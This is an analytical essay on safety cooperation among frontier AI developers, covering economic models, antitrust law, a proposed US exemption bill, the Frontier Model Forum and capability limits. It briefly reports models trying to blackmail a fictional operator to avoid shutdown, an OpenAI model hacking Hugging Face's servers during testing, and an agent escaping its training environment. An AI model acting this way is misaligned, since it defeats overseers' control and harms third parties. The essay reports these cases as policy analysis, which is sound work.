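Developers could also make restraint a condition of sharing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and a leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when technological leadership is very valuable, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

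### Research that improves safety and capability together

Some safety research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also attracts customers by making a system more useful. In the illustrative model, this raises both v and θ. If each rises by 8, to 18 and 14 respectively, and λ stays at 5, a firm acting alone does 21.2 units of research, but joint budgets reduce that to 16.8. Without the added commercial value, joint budgets increased research.

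It also makes firms reluctant to share. When a firm shares a result it would otherwise have kept private, its own payoff changes by λ − θ, and its rival gains v + λ.

| | Pure safety result | Result that also improves capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giver's loss per result | 1 | 9 |
| Receiver's gain per result | 15 | 23 |
| Net gain to a leader that gives three and receives one | +12 | −4 |

An equal exchange is worth 14 to each firm in both cases. But a leader with more to teach than to learn would share only the pure safety results. Even in an equal exchange, a firm that secretly withheld a result would save 9 instead of 1, so firms would be much more tempted to free-ride.

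Askell and colleagues described practical versions of the same problem in 2019. Research ideas, data and code were hard to separate from product plans and company infrastructure, and security concerns sometimes made joint analysis of a system difficult. They suggested collaborating on common tests, datasets for safety research, methods of proving what a system can do, and defences against misuse such as fake video and audio. These are sensible places to start because many reveal little about how to build a better product. Cooperation is harder on methods that are part of training itself, because a developer can't explain what made its model safer without also revealing what made it perform well.

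Sharing capability research would not necessarily speed up the race, however. In the Kamien–Muller–Zang model, firms that shared all results but kept separate budgets did less research, because none could get ahead. Less research is a drawback when the research cuts costs, but it could be an advantage when the research adds danger. Gan finds that if all developers published their capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers release findings late and keep some back, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish.

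## What competition law allows AI developers to do together

Competition law restricts joint research much less than agreements to hold back. American developers can usually share safety methods, but an agreement to delay an AI model could be illegal whatever the motive. In Gan's model, however, a common limit on speed improved safety far more than extra research did.

### Two tests for agreements between rivals

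Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between rivals, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal per se, meaning a plaintiff doesn't have to show that they harmed competition. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

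Suppose four developers jointly run a library of prompts that get past their models' safeguards. Under the rule of reason, a customer who sued them would first have to show that the arrangement harmed competition, perhaps because the developers also used their meetings to compare release dates. The developers could respond that the library improved all their products. The customer could still win by showing that the developers could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition, such as by sending the prompts through an outside body. But if the four had agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court might rule on the agreement without considering their reasons.

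*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) discusses a coordinated pause as a hard case. Developers would tell one another when a model failed a safety test, and all would stop work on that type of model until they had dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful form of cooperation, but a court could easily see it as a limit on output.

A company that pauses on its own doesn't break Section 1, which covers only agreements. But OpenAI promises in its charter that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Keeping this promise could create an agreement to limit output, because the other project would presumably have to accept the help.

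### Safety as a defence

The leading case on safety arguments is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, badly designed structures that endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the claim was true. Firms can defend an agreement by showing that it helps competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because only Congress can make an exception on that ground.

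Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would make much the same argument as the engineers. They would do better to argue that cooperation makes their products safer and therefore more attractive, since courts do count improvements in quality. That argument works for a shared filter that customers want, but it is much weaker for a pause that protects people who never use AI, because courts applying the rule of reason mainly consider competition and customers in the affected market. Courts are least likely to count the benefit to outsiders, which was the largest reason to do more safety work in the illustrative safety model.

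Judges have some reason to be wary. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used fire-safety code. They recruited new members to the association that wrote the code and had them vote against plastic at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow it lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court let a verdict against one of the steel makers stand.

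### Laws that favour joint research

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, when many American firms said fear of antitrust suits was making it harder to compete with Japan. In 1993, Congress extended the law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, to cover joint production.

The law guarantees that courts will judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason. It also limits damages for members that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case normally receives three times the loss, but if the notice covered the conduct, the plaintiff receives only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. Members can also recover their own legal costs if the suit was frivolous. The government publishes the notices, and Sovinsky used them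 to study which firms had joined ventures, as did Duso and colleagues.

Felstead argues that well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, because the law covers theoretical work, experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. The law doesn't cover agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a coordinated pause. It also generally excludes agreements that stop members from doing other research. That exclusion matters because Katz thought joint ventures were unlikely to hold back innovation as long as members could still do their own work.

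The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those whose benefits are large enough. Regulation 2023/1066 automatically exempts many joint research agreements. Felstead quotes the regulation's premise that cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. To qualify, an agreement must give all partners access to the final results, and if the partners compete, their combined market share must not exceed 25% when they sign.

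Three developers with 10% of the market each would be over the limit. Their project could still be legal, but they would have to show that it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough of it in place. The partners lose the exemption if they fix prices or, with a few exceptions, limit output or sales. European rules are looser than American ones in one respect, because they let the partners agree to do no separate research on the same problem while the joint project lasts. Such a clause avoids duplication, but it also removes independent work that could reveal weaknesses in the joint project.

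### The gap in official guidance

Until recently, American firms could also consult guidelines on collaboration that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. These described "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge an agreement. For joint research, one zone required at least three other independent research efforts that could compete with the venture's. If six developers were capable of the same safety research, a venture inside the zone could have included at most three of them. The safety zones did not cover agreements that were illegal per se.

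The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines, with comments due by 24 April. In the FTC announcement, Ferguson blamed the withdrawal on "spite and resentment" and said it had left millions of businesses without guidance.

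The agencies were still working on replacement guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that they had issued nothing on AI security by early August. They appear to have issued no new guidelines since then.

Developers can instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, which might be acceptable for a three-year research project but is too slow for engineers who have found a flaw in a rival's model and want to warn the rival the same day.

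### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026, with a companion bill in the House. It follows a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The new bill covers six risks:

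- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious consequences for security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down, for example by deceiving them.
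- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these.
- Intruders gain access to AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these, or that benefits one of the four countries.

The first risk includes distillation, training a new model on an existing model's answers to reproduce its abilities cheaply. Many ordinary safety problems, such as biased decisions or bad medical advice, are not on the list.

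The bill would protect two kinds of cooperation on the risks it lists. Firms could exchange information or assistance, including software, computing hardware, data and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI. Limiting testing can make sense because tests themselves can cause harm. An OpenAI model recently hacked into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation.

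Both kinds of cooperation must have the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk, so no more than an insubstantial part of the cooperation can serve other purposes. A shared list of accounts that attackers have used fits this requirement better than joint research does, because a method that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too. An unplanned commercial benefit might not matter, since the test concerns purpose, but a firm that joined partly to improve its product could lose its protection.

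An agreement to delay a release raises a similar problem. Suppose one developer is ready to release a model and another is three months behind. If they agree to wait three months because both models could help someone make a weapon, the second developer also gets time to catch up. Emails in which its staff welcomed the extra time could weaken its defence, even if the danger was real.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so firms can use it only after they are sued. They must then prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the permitted purpose. Firms that receive information must also use it for a listed risk and have reasonable controls against other uses, such as keeping it from their product teams. These conditions deter abuse, but a cautious lawyer would still have to consider the cost of a long court case.

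Under the bill, firms that plan a joint delay or limit must first send the Justice Department a written description of the risk and the proposed restriction. They don't need its approval or have to wait for a reply, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The notices would be secret, unlike those under the cooperative research law, so customers and excluded rivals might never learn why a product was late. The bill is weaker on transparency, time limits and review than Felstead's proposal, which would have allowed limits on output only through a process that had all three.

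**Injunctions.** The Attorney General could ask a court to stop cooperation that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not prevent an injunction if the firms failed to prove their purpose, or if the government showed that their actions would probably increase the listed risks overall. A pause might increase them by letting a less careful developer take the lead. But the bill has no general test of whether a restriction is larger than necessary. A court might treat an excessive delay as evidence of another motive, but firms that sincerely chose a two-year pause could still be protected even if two months would have been enough.

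The sponsors' descriptions make the safeguards sound broader than they are. The press release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents price fixing, market allocation and boycotts as explicitly prohibited. In the bill, that list limits only the protection for exchanging information and assistance. The main safeguard for joint delays is the exclusive-purpose test. The summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, mentions advance notice before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for delays and limits.

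The table compares current US law with what the bill would add.

| What developers do | Likely treatment now | What the bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| Share attack data or safety tests | Rule of reason, usually lawful | A defence if the work concerns a listed risk |
| Run a joint safety laboratory | Rule of reason, with lower damages if they notify the authorities | A defence if almost none of the work has another purpose |
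| Set a minimum safety standard that any firm may exceed | Rule of reason, with more risk if it shuts out rivals | A defence for listed risks, probably with notice if it limits releases |
| Agree to delay a model | Possibly illegal per se | A defence for listed risks, with notice |
| Agree on prices or divide up customers | Illegal per se | Nothing |

None of this would change European law, so developers that sell in Europe could still face an investigation there for a delay that American law allowed.

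### The bill's progress

Both versions went to their chambers' judiciary committees, according to PolicySoup's pages on the Senate bill and the House bill. The sponsors also tried a faster route through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that Schiff and Banks submitted a version as an amendment to that bill on 13 July. The Senate ordered the amendment to "lie on the table", which left it available for later consideration.

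That earlier version was narrower in that it protected the exchange of information and assistance to coordinate a delay, while the July 23 bill expressly protects the agreement to delay.

It is unclear whether the exemption will survive in the defence bill. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. Claims Journal also cited an unnamed source who said that the Schiff–Banks bill was now part of the defence bill, but it put the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year as slim. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The full Senate had yet to vote, and a final text still had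 to be negotiated.

The Trump administration seems unlikely to help. On 15 September Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for regulation, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The administration has since called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That criticism concerned a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, so it may not apply to sharing information about foreign theft.

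### The class action over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. He asked the government to mediate talks between them or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

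Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. US law generally protects such joint requests.

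No court appears to have ruled on the case. The subscribers' first difficulty will be showing an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have needed facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. Four executives who say publicly that slowing down is a good idea may only share an opinion. Evidence that they then settled on dates or limits would greatly strengthen the case. The subscribers would also have to show a loss, which is difficult if no particular model came out late.

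Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because the companies have to pay lawyers and may have to hand over internal messages. Official guidance offers limited protection because the FTC and the Justice Department can promise not to sue, but they can't stop customers from suing.

### How much antitrust fear matters

Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, gave Congress the most specific evidence that competition law deters cooperation. He testified that members had to be cautious "to even have a conversation about how to identify distillation" and had never discussed how to counter it. Each company sees only some of the suspicious accounts, so not discussing distillation could help attackers who use several companies' models.

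Just Security adds that employees of leading developers often say privately that company lawyers block cooperation. The article's writers developed their own legislative proposal, and their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the bill's sponsors. But they acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust law might be the reason, but a desire to protect trade secrets would explain the choice equally well. Drug companies withheld data from their safety consortium for competitive as well as legal reasons, even though the regulator had encouraged the work.

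OpenAI disputes that the law is an obstacle. Altman said that developers need not wait for an exemption to begin working together on safety. Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, saw no need for a waiver and compared its talks with Anthropic and Google to safety cooperation among airlines. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more cooperation than the debate suggests. But Google supports the bill.

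These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different activities. OpenAI is probably right about sharing tests and safety methods. Amodei's concern is more justified for a joint slowdown, where the engineers' case is an obstacle and subscribers have already sued. Countering distillation falls in between. Sharing signs of an attack is probably lawful, but an agreement to refuse service to the same suspected customers could look like a boycott.

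The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts in November about a slowdown. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies, including faster business review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting courts weigh safety against competition at all and feared that other social goals would soon be used the same way. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, which would also remove the need for rivals to reach agreements.

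The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and did not publish the panelists' names or a count of their answers. Its question was about slowing or coordinating releases, so the result is weak evidence about an exemption limited to sharing information. Still, the experts' preference for guidance fits the evidence that uncertainty is a large part of the problem. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao are more hostile, and in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) they call the request for an exemption a ruse.

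Developers could test the claim that antitrust law keeps them from cooperating on safety by asking the Justice Department to review a specific project, such as shared tests on unreleased models. A senior US official has said that enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. If the department approved the project and the companies still didn't share their models, antitrust law would no longer be a good explanation.

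## Safety collaborations among frontier AI developers

Frontier developers already exchange some safety information and jointly fund a little outside research. In September 2026 they promised to meet regularly to discuss standards, and some of their leaders now want limits on development. The models' predictions differ for each kind of arrangement.

| What it does | Arrangement | Participants | Obligations | Results by early December 2026 | Not public |
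|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares results | Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six developers | No duty to share; recipients may use the information only for safety and security | Exchanges of attack methods, guidance and test sets | How much each member shares |
| Shares results | OpenAI–Anthropic tests | The two companies | None after the tests | Two reports in August 2025 | Any results on unreleased models |
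| Pools money | AI Safety Fund | Four developers and several philanthropic donors | None beyond the gifts | Grants to outside researchers | How much each donor gave |
| Sets standards | White House Accord | Five developers and Nvidia | Internal controls, audits and board oversight, with no legal force | A short signed text | What the companies discuss when they meet |
| Sets standards | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided | None | Draft rules and penalties |
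| Limits development | OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Any developer that adopts them | Stop at each limit until safeguards are good enough | Measurements from OpenAI and Anthropic | Other developers' measurements |

None of these arrangements has a common laboratory or sets members' safety budgets jointly.

### Information sharing at the Frontier Model Forum

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They can share information about weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get past safeguards; people who try to break into or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or act without human control.

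The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence) and smaller developers such as Cohere are not listed.

By February 2026 members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions about biology and cybersecurity that could be asked for harmless or dangerous purposes. The Forum says that sharing has made members' models safer, but gives no examples that an outsider could check and no figures for each member's contributions.

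In the Kamien–Muller–Zang model, firms that share results but keep separate budgets do less research, because each discovery also helps their rivals. That effect is probably small here, because much of what members exchange is information they would collect anyway while monitoring their own products, and a company won't stop looking for attacks on its model because a rival might hear about them. The agreement also focuses on dangers such as biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, where an accident at one company could lead to restrictions on all of them. In the illustrative safety model, sharing makes both firms safer when common harm is strong.

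Free riding is a more serious concern. A member can read the others' warnings while contributing few of its own. Without figures on each member's contributions, nobody outside the Forum can tell whether this happens.

Members may use what they receive for only nine purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and responding to incidents. This rule makes sharing less risky for the giver, even if the Forum can't enforce it perfectly. In the safety model, a firm loses 1 by sharing a pure safety result and 9 by sharing one that also improves its rival's product. Suppose a leader follows the rule and gives three results for every one it receives, and each result it receives is worth 15 to it. It breaks even if half of what it gives away improves rivals' products, since its average loss is then 5 per result. Without the rule, it would lose 27 on the three results it gives and gain at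 most 23 from the one it receives.

The Forum also wants to keep information sharing separate from the reports that companies must make to regulators. It argues that companies would share less if doing so created a duty to report, and that voluntary channels are better for near misses. The drug companies' caution about their data makes this believable. But keeping the two separate could mean that a company's rivals learn about a near miss while regulators and the public do not.

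Companies outside the Forum may also need the information its members share. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face is not a Forum member, so the agreement gave it no access to members' warnings. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but this would still leave out many companies that AI models might attack.

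In November 2025, OpenAI said in *AI progress and recommendations* that frontier developers should share safety research and agree on safety principles. It also suggested common standards for testing whether developers can control their models (quoted in Rediff, 2025). No public agreement yet commits developers to share their safety research in general.

### The tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

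In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, generally behaved as well as Claude or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. All the models except o3 sometimes agreed with users too readily. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being shut down.

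OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but were easier to trick into breaking their rules than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke factual errors, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models refused less often but made more mistakes.

Tests like these can find problems that a developer's own staff missed, because the rival uses different methods. Each company also learns how careful the other is, and in the model by Askell and colleagues, this knowledge can make a company more willing to be careful itself. But the results are a poor basis for ranking the two companies, because each designed its tests around its own models and may already have trained those models to do well on similar tests.

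A single exercise on released models is also weak evidence of whether the companies would cooperate when more was at stake. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of use, but still allowed access for safety tests. So rivals can continue a safety exchange during a commercial dispute, at least when the exchange doesn't reveal how they train their models.

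### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million from the companies and philanthropic donors, including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The fund pays researchers outside the companies. The Frontier Model Forum announced the fund's latest grantees in December 2025.

The fund is tiny compared with SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million a year. If developers paid 0.1% of sales, a tenth of SEMATECH's basic rate, a developer with $10 billion in annual AI revenue would owe $10 million a year, roughly the total that all the fund's donors first pledged.

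Free riding would explain the fund's small size. Any developer can use published research whether or not it helped pay for it, and in the simplest model of a shared project, adding members doesn't increase the total contribution. But developers may also prefer to pay their own researchers, who have better access to unreleased models, and the fund's size alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

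Paying outsiders avoids some of the problems of a shared laboratory, because members don't have to send their best staff or reveal what they know. If the fund grew, dues based on revenue would protect better against free riding than voluntary gifts would.

### Common standards

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Developers are supposed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and report to a committee of independent directors. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

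Unlike the Forum, the Accord includes SpaceXAI. It has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

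A shared minimum is most useful when one careless developer can harm all the others. Members can still compete to exceed it, so the Accord is much less like a cartel than the carmakers' agreement on AdBlue tanks. The Accord's main weakness is that each company appears free to choose its own auditor and decide how much to publish, so rivals learn little about whether the company has kept its promises.

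The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could deal with part of this. It began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order lacked support inside the administration. They then decided to proceed alone and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

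The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the plan is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, but that the new body's enforcement powers are still unclear.

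FINRA works largely because of those powers. Most American brokers must belong to it by law, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees it. A developer could leave a voluntary authority when a rule became burdensome. In coalition theory's terms, the group would be stable only if members lost more by leaving than by following the rule. That could happen if insurers or large customers insisted on certification.

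If AI developers certified auditors jointly, no company could choose an unusually lenient one, but the companies could also agree to reject strict ones. Similarly, the American carmakers allegedly assessed outside patents jointly to avoid bidding against one another. Giving independent directors a majority of votes on certification would reduce the risk that companies reject auditors for being strict.

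### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case AI systems begin to design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

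The signatories say that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this a prisoner's dilemma and reports that OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording. In a true prisoner's dilemma, though, each company would do better by racing even if it knew the others would slow down, so better monitoring wouldn't help without penalties for racing.

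The situation may be less difficult than that. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies may either race or pace themselves when the risk of disaster is moderate, and each is willing to pace itself if it expects the others to. Monitoring could then be enough. Which description fits depends on how much danger the companies believe a race creates. Their leaders' public statements are weak evidence of that belief because leaders give up little by talking about danger.

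OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent escaped from a training environment in September. The company says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

In his September essay, Amodei went further than the July statement by calling for an actual slowdown. Yildirim reports that Amodei suggested an antitrust waiver and a standards body as ways for the government to make this possible. No public agreement on dates or limits followed.

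Two months later, OpenAI proposed a more specific mechanism. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to Constantin, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

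### Measuring what the limits would limit

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Then

loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 half the time and 1/16 the other half. Its loss is 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

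Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss figures in November 2026, although they show competitors where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as considering common safety measures urgent enough to justify this. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's pretraining loss too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed work on shared measures but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that limiting loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

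OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same perplexity as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. A limit on perplexity at GPT-4's level would therefore have done little to slow that progress.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of those models (likely range 35% to 75%). At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months (range 16 to 34), which would still be a considerable slowdown. But the estimate covers only open models, and developers that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into other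 methods, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

Perplexity is also difficult to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their perplexities are about 7.4 and 12.2. Measuring loss per character would correct for this, but the companies would also need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

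Even an imperfect measure could make restraint easier, because hidden progress is one reason pacing is hard in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The measure would be more useful if an outsider ran the tests, since companies now publish their own figures and choose when. There is also a risk in telling a company exactly how far behind it is, since participants in the race experiment were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were losing.

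### Safety research under a capability limit

An agreed limit on capability is closer to an output restriction than anything else developers have proposed. That makes it the riskiest form of cooperation under competition law, and the US bill on AI collaboration would only partly change this.

Kaplan describes Pachocki's version as limits that each developer would adopt individually. Altman has said he hopes the field can agree on them. A company that sets its own limit, without any agreement or understanding with rivals about what they will do, faces much less legal risk but is more exposed to competition from rivals that keep going.

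A capability limit differs from the carmakers' agreement because it wouldn't stop anyone from making a safer product. It could increase safety research, depending on how developers pass it. Suppose four developers have reached a limit, and research costing 60 would provide the safeguards needed to pass. If only the developer that does the research can pass, and passing first is worth 100 to it, it will pay for the research. If the research raises the limit for all four at once and each gains only 30, none will pay for it alone, even though together they would gain 120.

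Letting each developer pass the limit individually therefore gives developers a stronger reason to do safety research, but it preserves the race and gives each developer a reason to declare its own safeguards sufficient, which makes an independent judge more important. If the limit rose for everyone at once, developers would need to share the cost of the research, and none of the proposals explains how.

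Another problem is that developers outside the arrangement, like firm C in the three-firm example, could catch up or take the lead while members waited. American developers worry most about Chinese companies, whose freely available models are close behind. The July statement therefore called for an international effort, but an agreement with Chinese developers would be harder to monitor than one among companies in California.

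### The entrenchment charge

Critics suspect that large developers want safety rules that would protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the leading companies deciding what those are and who gets a say. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC is similarly suspicious of the companies because regulation could keep competitors out, and an antitrust exemption would then let the remaining companies cooperate.

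The developers reply that they can't be cautious alone. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, careful companies would fall behind careless ones. That is a reasonable description of the incentives in several of the models, but the argument would also suit a company that wanted less competition.

The concern is strongest for testing and audit requirements. If certification cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% at one with $100 million. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would protect most small companies. Yildirim reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill OpenAI supports, would require audits only of the leading developers. The problem would remain if customers began to demand the same certificate from every developer.

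Capability limits have a more mixed effect. The leaders reach a limit first, so companies behind them can catch up. But a new company often needs a clearly better product to persuade customers to switch, and a limit would stop it from offering one. The leaders would keep their existing advantages in customers, data centres and brand. A limit that lasted for years would therefore be more suspicious than one that lasted a few months.

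Other critics think self-regulation would be too weak. Stan cites Bill Gates, who said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Both criticisms could be right, because the Standards Authority might be unable to discipline its three founders and still set tests that smaller companies had to pass. Giving outsiders votes, publishing the reasons for each standard and letting companies appeal to someone independent would help with both problems.

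### What happened to members' own safety work

No public data appear to show how the Forum's members changed their safety spending or staffing after joining, or after signing the 2025 agreement. The Forum's progress report has no such figures. It is therefore impossible to say whether cooperation has increased safety research, reduced it or made no difference.

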